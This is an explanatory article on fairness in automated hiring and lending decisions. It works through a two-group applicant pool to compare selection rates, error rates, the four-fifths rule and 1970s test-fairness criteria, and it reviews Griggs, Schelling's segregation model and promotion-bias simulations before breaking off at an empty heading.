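# Fairness and discrimination in automated decisions: measuring unfairness and using simulation to reduce it

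## Basic concepts: how an automated decision can treat groups unequally

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how decisions that computers make, or help to make, treat different groups of people. It draws on statistics, economics, computer science and law, and deals mostly with things that not everyone who wants them can have, such as jobs, loans, university places and release on bail. Insurers and banks have long scored people with statistical formulas. Employers, lenders and public agencies now also use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past examples, and language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. American researchers and courts took up the question of what makes a decision rule unfair after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, before most of this technology existed, and computer scientists returned to much the same questions in the 2010s.

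### From records to a score, and from a score to a decision

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, imagine a hiring committee that knows only two things about each applicant, a college grade average and an interview score. The company has the same two figures for people it hired earlier, along with their performance reviews after two years in the job. A learning program looks for the formula that best reproduces those reviews. In the simplest version the formula is a weighted sum,

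score = a + b × grades + c × interview,

and the program picks a, b and c so that the squared gaps between the scores and the actual reviews add up to as little as possible. New applicants then get a score from the same formula. A threshold turns the score into a decision: the company takes everyone above the line and turns away everyone below it. A language model that reads a résumé and returns a mark out of ten fits the same pattern, though its formula is far too large for anyone to read.

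Where to put the threshold is a separate choice from how to compute the score. Suppose the score is a reliable probability p that the applicant can do the job. Hiring risks the cost of a bad hire, with probability 1 − p, and rejecting risks the cost of losing a good one, with probability p. Hiring is the cheaper bet when

p > cost of a bad hire ÷ (cost of a bad hire + cost of a missed good one).

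If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. Barocas and his co-authors work through this case in their chapter *Classification*. If a bad hire is three times as bad as rejecting a good candidate, the threshold rises to 3/4. Many employers instead let the number of vacancies set the threshold. With ten vacancies, the threshold is the tenth-best score.

### A worked applicant pool

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. For example, suppose 100 people from each of two protected groups, A and B, apply for a job. Fifty of the applicants from A and 30 of those from B are qualified, meaning they can do the job. A screening tool selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from A, and 24 qualified and 14 unqualified applicants from B.

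| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of applicants who are qualified | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Selection rate: share of applicants whom the tool selects | 50/100 = 50% | 38/100 = 38% |
| True positive rate: share of qualified people whom the tool selects | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of unqualified people whom the tool selects | 10/50 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
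| Precision: share of selected people who are qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 24/38 = 63% |

"Positive" here means the favourable decision. Studies of loan default or reoffending often use it for the bad outcome, which swaps the meanings of the two error rates and causes confusion.

The tool makes the right call for 80 people out of 100 in each group, yet its precision differs by 17 percentage points. The base rate is responsible. Write b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Then

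precision = bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f).

If a tool accepts 80% of qualified people (t = 0.8) and 20% of unqualified people (f = 0.2) in both groups, the share of accepted people who are qualified still depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5 in group A, that share is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. With a base rate of 0.3 in group B, it is 0.24/0.38, or 63%, because a larger share of group B is unqualified and could be accepted by mistake.

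An applicant from B can complain that the tool selects 38% of B and 50% of A. The employer can reply that qualified applicants in both groups have the same 80% chance of being selected. A manager who sees 14 of the 38 recruits from B struggling, against 10 of the 50 from A, may suspect that the tool is more lenient toward B. All three have the arithmetic right but disagree about which rate should be equal, and researchers later turned each position into a formal criterion.

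### Where unfairness gets in

The pool example assumes that we know who is qualified, which is the hardest thing to know. A real employer has only records, which reflect the opinions of the people who made them. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, warned the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, about programs that learn from an employer's old hiring decisions. If the employer used to reject people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the program can learn to do the same. Performance reviews carry a similar risk. Suppose 40 members of a group do their jobs well, but managers give only 30 of them good reviews. A program that learns to pick out exactly those 30 has a true positive rate of 100% according to the company's records. Its real rate is 75%, but checking it against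 the same records won't reveal the ten good workers it missed.

Accurate records can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. An employer can't directly record whether someone is a "good employee", so someone has to choose a stand-in, such as review scores, sales closed or months before quitting. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 in each group would do the work well, but only 50 in A and 30 in B would stay three years, because most of B lives further from the office. The groups have the same base rate if the tool predicts quality of work, but choosing to predict length of stay introduces a 20-point gap. Barocas and colleagues point out that customers can be prejudiced too, so sales figures may not be a safer choice than a manager's review.

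Groups with few past examples tend to get worse predictions. Barocas and Selbst described older employees who excel at a job but have different backgrounds from the many younger employees who also excel. A program has too few examples of the older ones to learn which of their qualities matter. An overall error rate can hide this problem. If a tool gets 27 of 900 majority applicants and 23 of 100 minority applicants wrong, its overall error rate is 5%, but its error rate for the minority is 23%.

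Sometimes the employer has records on enough people but too little detail about each of them. If it judges skill by a university's reputation, it will overlook able people who didn't attend a prestigious one, and it will overlook more of them in groups that attend prestigious universities less often. Better information usually exists, but it costs money to obtain, unlike the university's name.

No employer learns how the people it rejected would have done. In the worked example, the company will see how 50 recruits from A and 38 from B perform, but it will never find out that it turned away ten qualified people from A and six from B. It can therefore compute selection rates and precision from its own records, but not true or false positive rates. Barocas and his co-authors discuss this "selective labels" problem in another chapter, *Testing discrimination in practice*. The direct solution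 is to accept some applicants regardless of their score, but organisations rarely do this, and it raises ethical problems.

Raising the threshold can widen the relative gap between groups even if the data stay the same. Suppose the tool's threshold is 60 points, and 20 of the 50 people it selects from A scored above 80, compared with 10 of the 38 from B. Raising the threshold to 80 lowers the selection rates from 50% and 38% to 20% and 10%, so B's rate drops from about three quarters of A's to half. The company could instead keep the threshold at 60 for A and lower it for B until 12 more people from B pass and the selection rates match. Barocas and colleagues call this crude because it redistributes jobs by group membership and ignores why the scores differ. It also raises legal questions about treating individuals differently by group.

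### Why deleting the protected trait does not remove it

American designers usually leave race out of a program's inputs, a practice that *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, links to US equality law's commitment to formal colour-blindness. Leaving out a protected trait may not prevent discrimination, however, because the permitted data can include proxies, which carry information about that trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses the word in this sense, for a feature whose correlation with a protected class can lead to indirect discrimination. Statisticians also use it for something that stands in for what is hard to observe, as arrests do for crimes.

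*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the textbook for Stanford's MS&E 125, introduces the problem with a small simulation of a model that has no race column but does have a correlated postcode. A version with the worked pool can be done by hand. Suppose 80 of A's applicants live in the north of a city and 20 in the south, while 20 of B's live in the north and 80 in the south. Within each group, qualified people are spread evenly. The north then has 40 qualified people from A and 6 from B, or 46 out of 100. The south has 10 from A and 24 from B, or 34 out of 100. A program that uses only the postcode gives every northerner a score of 46% and every southerner 34%. With a threshold of 40%, it selects everyone in the north, which is 80% of A and 20% of B. These selection rates are much further apart than the base rates of 50% and 30%.

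Real files seldom contain one clue that strong, but they contain many weak ones. Barocas and his co-authors mention that visiting the website Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female in the United States, which is useful only when combined with other clues in a long browsing history. As an idealised example, suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each item, and the items follow bell curves and vary independently. With n items, a program can predict a person's group correctly with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives an accuracy of 54% with one item, 69% with 25 and 84% with 100. Items in a real file overlap, so accuracy climbs more slowly. Still, if the protected trait helped to predict the target, a program that no longer has that column can often reconstruct it from the others,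 without anyone intending it.

Deleting the proxies too is seldom practical, because many of them are relevant to the job. The age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, but it also reflects how much practice they have had. Evolv, a company that sold tools for predicting which employees would quit, found that commuting distance was among the best predictors. It stopped using distance because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst, who described the case to the Commission, saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a useful predictor can correlate with a protected trait before using it becomes unacceptable.

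### Dislike and statistical discrimination

Economists had already asked why an employer would treat equally able people differently. In a 1957 book, Gary Becker attributed this to taste: some employers dislike a group and will pay to avoid it. He measured the dislike with a "discrimination coefficient", d, such that an employer who could hire a member of the group at wage w behaves as if the wage were w(1 + d). Suppose a worker from group A costs $20 an hour and an equally productive worker from group B costs $18. An employer who dislikes group B, with d = 0.15, treats the $18 as $20.70, hires from A, and loses $2 an hour. Becker described that employer's position as "I'm losing" in a 1993 remark quoted by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation.

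Becker (1992) argued in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* that competition may not end discrimination, even if it drives employers who discriminate out of business, because employees who refuse to work under a Black manager and customers who avoid a Black salesman are far more important sources of discrimination than employers. Competition removes their influence only if the minority can turn to enough efficient segregated firms and markets.

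In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described how an employer can discriminate without disliking anyone. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses a group average in place of information it lacks about the individual. Borjas and Goldberg (1978), in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, summarise Arrow's model, in which equally productive workers can earn different wages if screening is costly and employers expect different productivity from different groups.

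Suppose an employer hiring from the worked pool knows both base rates and learns only that an applicant has passed the screening tool. The employer's best estimate of the probability that the applicant is qualified is 80% for someone from A and 63% for someone from B, the two precision figures in the table. If the employer requires a probability of at least 70%, everyone from A who passed is hired and nobody from B is, including the 24 who could have done the job. Becker noted that low expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because people in a group that employers expect less of may invest less in education and training and then become less productive.

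A program built to predict as accurately as possible, with group membership among its inputs, is a statistical discriminator by design. A program without that input comes close if it has good proxies for group membership. Dislike of a group doesn't affect a program's predictions unless someone programs it in, but the program can learn managers' dislikes from their reviews of employees.

Barocas and colleagues nonetheless treat the distinction as fairly unimportant, partly because the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. They cite an experiment by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, who sent testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The dealers may have disliked Black customers, or they may have used race to guess who would pay more. Neither motive covers earlier causes, such as unequal schools. Some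 people also use the distinction to argue against any intervention, saying that firms that discriminate out of dislike will lose money and that statistical discrimination is either justified or impossible to stop. Barocas and colleagues reply that this policy does not follow from the economic models. That seems right, because the 24 qualified people from B lose their chance whether or not the employer's estimate was accurate.

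### Simulation and dual use

A simulation starts from stated assumptions, applies rules to invented cases and records the outcome. Fairness researchers simulate either a whole population or only the applicants.

In a simulated population, the researcher invents the people and usually the employer or lender as well. The postcode example is a very small simulated population. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals each follow set rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern. Because the researcher decides who is qualified, they can calculate every rate in the table, including those a real employer cannot observe, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions.

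In a correspondence test, a researcher sends fictitious applications to a real decision-maker, such as a recruiter or a language model, and compares the responses. The applications differ only in a signal of a protected trait, such as a name. The test needs no assumptions about how the decision-maker behaves. But the applicants never start work, so the test cannot show whether the decision-maker picks the people who would have done the job well.

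Research has dual use when it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, one employer could use a method for finding hidden proxies for race to remove them, while another could use it to build a hiring rule on those proxies and conceal deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst call this tactic masking.

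## Courts and test designers define unfair selection, 1964 to 1980

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) publishes, made it illegal for American employers to discriminate on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" such a trait, or to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of it. Neither clause settles whether an employer breaks the law by giving everyone the same test when most of one group fails it.

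While the Senate was debating the Civil Rights Act, an Illinois hearing examiner had just ruled that Motorola discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of unequal backgrounds. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), the Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, and so declined to rule on its fairness. Several senators feared that the federal law would end testing. Senator Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect "professionally developed ability tests". The Senate voted it down after opponents objected that a professional could design a discriminatory test, then accepted a version covering only tests not "designed, intended or used to discriminate".

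### Griggs and the two kinds of discrimination

Seven years later, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what "used to discriminate" meant. Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest wage was below the lowest wage in the other four departments. It then opened those departments to anyone with a high school diploma. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests as well. It later let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which is meant to measure general intelligence, and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates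 would have failed.

A federal appeals court found no intent to discriminate and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intentions do not excuse a test unrelated to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance. White employees without diplomas, hired before the company required them, were performing well and were promoted almost exactly in proportion to their share of the white workforce.

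Burger cited statistics in a footnote to show that the requirements disqualified Black workers at a higher rate (FindLaw, 2024). In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) divides 6 by 58 to get a ratio of about 10%. None of these figures are for applicants at the plant, but the lower courts had already accepted that white workers did far better on the requirements.

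The Court also set limits, holding that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications and had outlawed preference for any group, "minority or majority". Employers had to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

Lawyers now distinguish disparate treatment, in which an employer treats a person differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification. Duke Power's conduct before 1965 is an example of disparate treatment, and *Griggs* is the source of disparate impact. A disparate treatment claim requires proof of motive, though courts can sometimes infer motive from the pattern of decisions. In the *Teamsters* case of 1977, about 9% of a trucking company's 6,472 employees were Black or had Spanish surnames, but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance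 drivers (0.7%), who had the most desirable driving jobs, were in either group. The government added testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the finding of deliberate discrimination. In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the employer has to justify the gap itself, whatever caused it. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court refused to apply the same standard to claims under the Constitution, which require a discriminatory purpose.

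### From a disparity to a violation

A gap between groups does not by itself break the law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the justices set out an order of proof that passes the burden back and forth:

1. The people complaining show that a test selects applicants in a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the applicant pool.
2. The employer then has to prove that the test is related to the job.
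3. If it succeeds, the people complaining can still show that another test would serve the employer as well without a similar racial effect.

In the worked pool, applicants from B can point out that the tool selects 38% of their group and 50% of A. The employer can answer that qualified people in either group are four times as likely to be selected as unqualified ones, which is good evidence that the tool measures ability to do the job. Suppose a rival tool gives the same results for A but selects 27 of the 30 qualified applicants from B and 16 of the 70 unqualified ones. It selects 43 applicants from B instead of 38, and classifies 81 of the 100 correctly, one more than before. An employer that knew of the rival and kept the old tool would struggle to defend that choice.

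In *Albemarle* the U.S. Supreme Court treated such an alternative as evidence that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. In *Wards Cove* (1989) the Court lightened the second step by requiring employers only to produce evidence of a business justification, not to persuade a court of it. Congress put the burden of persuasion back on employers in 1991 and wrote into Title VII that an employer violates the law if it refuses to adopt an alternative that the complaining party has demonstrated.

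### The four-fifths rule

None of this told an employer how big a gap had to be before it mattered. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor replaced two competing sets of federal guidance with the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the worked pool,

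38% ÷ 50% = 0.76,

so the tool gets a flag. If it had selected two more people from B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and there would have been no flag.

If a tool is flagged, the employer must justify it, usually with a validity study. The study can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures characteristics important to the work. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

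The rule is unreliable in small samples because a few decisions can change the ratio a lot. If a firm considers ten people from each group and decides every case by tossing a coin, it treats both groups equally, but there is still a 56% chance that one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's. With 100 people from each group the chance is about 11%, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that this leaves very small firms more exposed to liability than large ones.

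A significance test deals with the problem by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For two groups with m and n applicants and a combined selection rate p, the usual statistic is

z = difference in selection rates ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)).

In the pool, p is 88/200, or 0.44, and z is 0.12/0.070, or 1.71. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the gap is not statistically significant, even though the tool fails the four-fifths rule. But 200 applicants are too few to tell whether the tool is even-handed. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.76, but z would be 5.4, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

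Very large samples create the opposite difficulty, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from A and 4,800 of 10,000 from B, z is 2.8, which is significant, but the ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because its data cover thousands of applicants. Reporting both numbers makes sense, since the ratio measures the size of a gap and the test measures how easily chance could explain it.

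The agencies anticipated much of this. In the current guidelines, the EEOC (2024) allows a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. Agencies can also look at results over a longer period.

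Later users often dropped these qualifications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise computer scientists for turning the ratio into a "disparate impact" metric and building it into software as if it were the legal test. They argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. A court also has to decide which population to use for comparison. For example, a court could judge whether women are underrepresented among Brooklyn's firefighters by comparing them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins et al. show that cases have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

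They also point out that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the selection ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, but the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. The habit they criticise has lasted. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls the four-fifths rule "the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States".

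### Psychologists look for a formula

While lawyers argued about job-relatedness, psychologists who designed university entrance and employment tests were trying to define fairness mathematically. Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. Guion recognised that this definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe a probability of success.

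In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published a definition of test bias that researchers could check with data. A test is biased with respect to a group if the single line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together is consistently too high or too low for that group's members. If the line predicts a grade average of 2.8 for everyone who scores 600, but members of one group with that score average 3.0, the test underpredicts their grades. Cleary compared Black and white students at three state-supported colleges, identifying race from an admissions office's data, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little sign of the bias some had expected in the SAT, the main American entrance test. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

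Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that accurate prediction can still leave a group with very few places. In the earlier example of statistical discrimination, the employer hired all 50 people in A who passed the screening tool and nobody from B. Its predictions were right on average for both groups, so its selection would have been fair by Cleary's definition. Thorndike proposed instead that the number of people selected, divided by the number who are qualified, should be the same in each group. For that employer, the ratio is 50/50 = 1 for A and 0/30 = 0 for B. Thorndike was willing to use different cut-off scores for different groups to equalise the ratios.

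In 1973, Nancy Cole published a criterion under which a selection procedure is fair if qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. The same year, Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, a criterion under which the people selected from each group must be equally likely to succeed. Four decades later, computer scientists reinvented Cole's criterion as equal opportunity and the one Linn described as predictive parity.

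The worked pool shows how far apart these ideas are:

| Criterion | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Verdict on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (1978) | Selected ÷ applicants | 50/100 = 0.50 | 38/100 = 0.38 | Disfavours B |
| Thorndike (1971) | Selected ÷ qualified | 50/50 = 1.00 | 38/30 = 1.27 | Favours B |
| Cole (1973) | Qualified people selected ÷ qualified | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 | Fair |
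| Linn (1973) | Qualified people selected ÷ selected | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/38 = 0.63 | Favours B |

Meeting one criterion can worsen the result on another. To bring B's ratio down to 1, as Thorndike's criterion would require if A's ratio stayed the same, the tool would have to select only 30 people from B. The four-fifths ratio would then fall from 0.76 to 0.60. The criteria conflict because the four-fifths rule compares the number selected with the number who applied, while Thorndike's criterion compares it with the number who are qualified, and a smaller share of B is qualified. Thorndike's criterion therefore depends on accurate records of who is qualified. If managers had wrongly rated eight capable people in B as unqualified, the true number qualified would be 38 and the ratio would be exactly 1. Thorndike acknowledged this weakness, calling it an oversimplification to assume that the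 available measure of success is accurate and unbiased.

### Darlington's proof and the 1976 special issue

Richard Darlington put several of these definitions into a common form in 1971, using correlations, which run from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 for perfectly related ones (leaving aside negative values). Write g for the correlation between group membership and performance, and v for the correlation between test score and performance. Each definition then specifies how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership:

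- Cleary's definition: g ÷ v
- Thorndike's definition: g
- a third definition, under which group membership has no effect on scores once performance is taken into account: g × v
- a fourth, under which scores are unrelated to group membership: 0

If g is 0.2 and v is 0.5, the permitted correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly (v is 1) or performance is unrelated to group (g is 0). No real test is perfect, so wherever performance differs between groups, a test designer has to choose between them.

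The formulas also show that, oddly, Cleary's definition lets a worse test's scores correlate more strongly with group membership and still count as fair. The third definition requires a worse test to have a weaker correlation with group membership. Thorndike's value always lies between the two, but Darlington did not expect it to settle the matter, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the translation into correlations holds only if the variables follow a joint bell-curve distribution.

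By March 1976 there was enough interest for the *Journal of Educational Measurement* to devote a whole issue to the subject. In its lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that a definition of fair selection should also work for rejection. Thorndike's definition does not easily meet this requirement. The tool rejects 50 people from A, where 50 are unqualified, and 62 from B, where 70 are unqualified, so the ratios of rejected to unqualified people are 1.00 and 0.89. Cole's definition can be extended by also requiring that unqualified people have the same chance of rejection in each group. Petersen and Novick thought that both conditions could hold only if the groups had equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as a mistake. The worked pool is a counterexample because its base rates are 50% and 30%, yet the tool selects 80% of the qualified and rejects 80% of the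 unqualified in both groups.

### Why the debate faded

Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after that issue. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to competing definitions with no guidance on when to prefer one over another. Several participants had come to think that the choice was not technical. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and needed to be dealt with openly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions to rival ethical theories, such as individualism and proportional representation. Novick and Petersen complained that the formulas obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people.

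Some researchers proposed including value judgements in the calculation. Darlington suggested that an institution state how much predictive accuracy it would give up for more diversity, then choose the test that did best by that standard. Petersen and Novick wanted selection to maximise expected utility, counting reduced disadvantage as part of that utility. These proposals made the disagreement over values explicit, but someone still had to choose the numbers, and people who disagreed about the formulas were likely to disagree about the numbers too.

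Test designers meanwhile took on the more manageable problem of finding unfair questions within a test. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed checking whether people of the same ability were equally likely to answer a question correctly, whatever their group. In practice the measure of ability is usually the score on the whole test. If, among people with the same total score, 70% of group A and 55% of group B get a question right, the designers examine the question and may remove it. The method became standard in education. It can find a question that disadvantages one group in an otherwise fair test, but if the whole test puts a group at a disadvantage, the total scores will also understate that group's ability.

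In 2001 Cole called the results of the earlier work "ultimately disappointing", since it had produced no agreed way to determine whether a test is fair. In 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to report each person's test result as a percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. Someone who did better than 70% of their own group received a 70, whatever their raw score, so a common cut-off would select about the same share of every group. The practice became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991. Title VII now forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which also rules out Thorndike's separate cut-offs for racial groups.

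## The first computer models of segregation and biased promotion, 1971 to 2022

The courts and test designers of the 1970s mostly examined one decision at a time, such as whether a test was a fair way to fill a job. But the make-up of a city or a company results from thousands of separate decisions, and the overall pattern can look different from any of them. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling explored how people who choose where to live one at a time can end up segregated. He moved pieces by hand and told readers they could repeat the experiment with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels. Programmers later put the same rules into computers. In *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021), Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph trace the use of simulation to study unfairness back to this work.

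### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling's main example works as follows:

1. Take a board with 13 rows and 16 columns. Scatter 138 pieces over its 208 squares at random, half of them in each of two colours, and leave the rest empty.
2. For each piece, look at the eight surrounding squares. The piece is content if at least half of its neighbours are the same colour as itself. Empty squares don't count.
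3. Move each discontented piece to the nearest empty square where it would be content.
4. Continue until every piece is content, including any that became discontented because others moved.

At the start, 43 of the 138 pieces were discontented, and on average about half of a piece's neighbours shared its colour. By the end, that share had risen to five-sixths for one colour and four-fifths for the other, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the pieces in a different order from the same starting position, they separated even more, and two-thirds had no neighbour of the other colour.

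The separation goes far beyond what any piece requires because each move affects other pieces. Suppose a piece has four neighbours, two of each colour, and so stays where it is. If one neighbour of its own colour leaves, only one of the remaining three matches it, so it has to move too. Its departure may then cause the pieces it leaves behind to move, and its arrival elsewhere may cause pieces of the other colour to move.

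The result is very sensitive to the threshold. When pieces needed about a third of their neighbours to match them, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 matching neighbours for each one of the other colour. When they needed half, they ended up with more than four. A higher threshold makes more pieces move at the start, sends each of them to a place with more of its own colour, and causes more of the pieces that first stayed put to move later.

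A mixed arrangement could have met every piece's threshold. If the colours alternate like the squares of a chessboard, each piece away from the edge has four neighbours of each colour. But the pieces don't reach that arrangement when they move one at a time, without regard to how the others will move. Hayes (2013) notes that researchers went on to study dozens of variants, but for years could prove little about how separation depends on the threshold, or even whether the moves always end.

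### What a separated board can and cannot explain

The model proves that fairly mild preferences are enough to produce strong segregation. Showing that they caused the segregation of a particular city would require evidence about that city, because other causes can produce the same pattern. In another version on the same board, Schelling gave each piece a preference for three neighbours of its own colour and no preference about the other colour. Just over 75% of neighbours matched, and 38% of pieces had no neighbour of the other colour, which is close to the first result. The two finished boards alone could not show which preferences had produced which. Schelling concluded that overall patterns usually reveal little about individual motives. A segregated neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence either that its residents are hostile to outsiders or that they like living in a segregated place.

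Schelling deliberately left out two other causes of segregation, organised exclusion and the sorting of people by income, and accepted that both might deserve more attention. Organised exclusion was common in American cities, including property deeds that barred Black buyers and lenders that avoided Black neighbourhoods, but his model has no equivalent of either. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in America.

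Even so, the model is relevant to remedies. If nobody wants to be in a very small minority, a fully segregated city is stable, because the first person to move into the other group's area would be in one. Schelling suggested that segregation might persist even if the economic differences that helped to create it disappeared.

### Small biases on a promotion ladder

In 1996 the psychologists Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich applied similar reasoning to companies in *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation*. They simulated what a small bias against women in performance ratings would do over many rounds of promotion. Some researchers had argued that a bias of this size was too small to matter much, because an employee's sex explained only a few per cent of the variation in ratings.

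The simulated company had eight levels, with 500 jobs at the bottom and ten at the top, and began with equal numbers of men and women. Each employee received a score from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and men received a few extra points. In each round, 15% of employees left at random. The highest scorers on the level below filled the vacancies, and new recruits, half of them women, joined at the bottom level. The simulation ran until newcomers had replaced all the original staff.

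The size of the bonus depends on how much of the variation in scores the researchers wanted sex to explain. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and their average scores differ by d standard deviations, then

share of variation due to sex = d² ÷ (d² + 4).

A share of 1% requires d = 0.20, or a bonus of 2 points, and with that bonus women held 35% of top-level jobs. A share of 5% requires d = 0.46, or a bonus of 4.6 points, which reduced women's share of those jobs to 29%.

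These shares are far below half because the top jobs go to people at the far end of the bell curve. Near the middle, a shift of two points makes little difference to who is above the line, but the further out the line is, the more the group with the bonus predominates. This can be calculated without simulating a company, by giving men the same bonus and picking the highest scorers from equal numbers of men and women:

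| Who is picked | Women's share if sex explains 1% of variation | Women's share if sex explains 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 46% | 41% |
| Top tenth | 41% | 31% |
| Top fiftieth | 38% | 24% |

The simulation has ten jobs at the top and 500 at the bottom. Its results don't match the last row exactly, partly because departures determine who is competing for each vacancy.

An auditor who checks each round of promotions separately could miss a large cumulative gap. Suppose that equal numbers of women and men start out, that women are promoted at r times the rate of men at each of seven steps, and that only the people promoted at one step compete at the next. The ratio of women to men at the top is then r⁷. For women to hold 35% of the top jobs, r has to be about 0.92, and for 29% it has to be about 0.88. Both values are well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. If r were exactly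 0.80, every step would still pass, but women would hold only 17% of the top jobs.

*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) extended the model to companies ranging from 757 managers on five levels to 27,531 on seven. Smaller companies tended to have more women near the top because getting there took fewer promotions. When a 5% bias in ratings was women's only disadvantage, they still held more of the upper jobs than the 17% the researchers had set as a target, so biased ratings alone did not produce a shortage that severe.

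They then added a division between line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it. With no bias in ratings, this division reduced women's share of chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Together with a 5% bias, it reduced the share to 5% in large companies and 10% in small ones. As on Schelling's board, the cause cannot be inferred from the final pattern, because a shortage of women at the top could come from biased ratings, from the way a company divides its jobs, or from both. Martell, Emrich and Robison-Cox (2012), in *From bias to exclusion*, nevertheless built a general theory of how small biases in judging individuals can add up to segregated organisations.

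### Hiring with a measured bias

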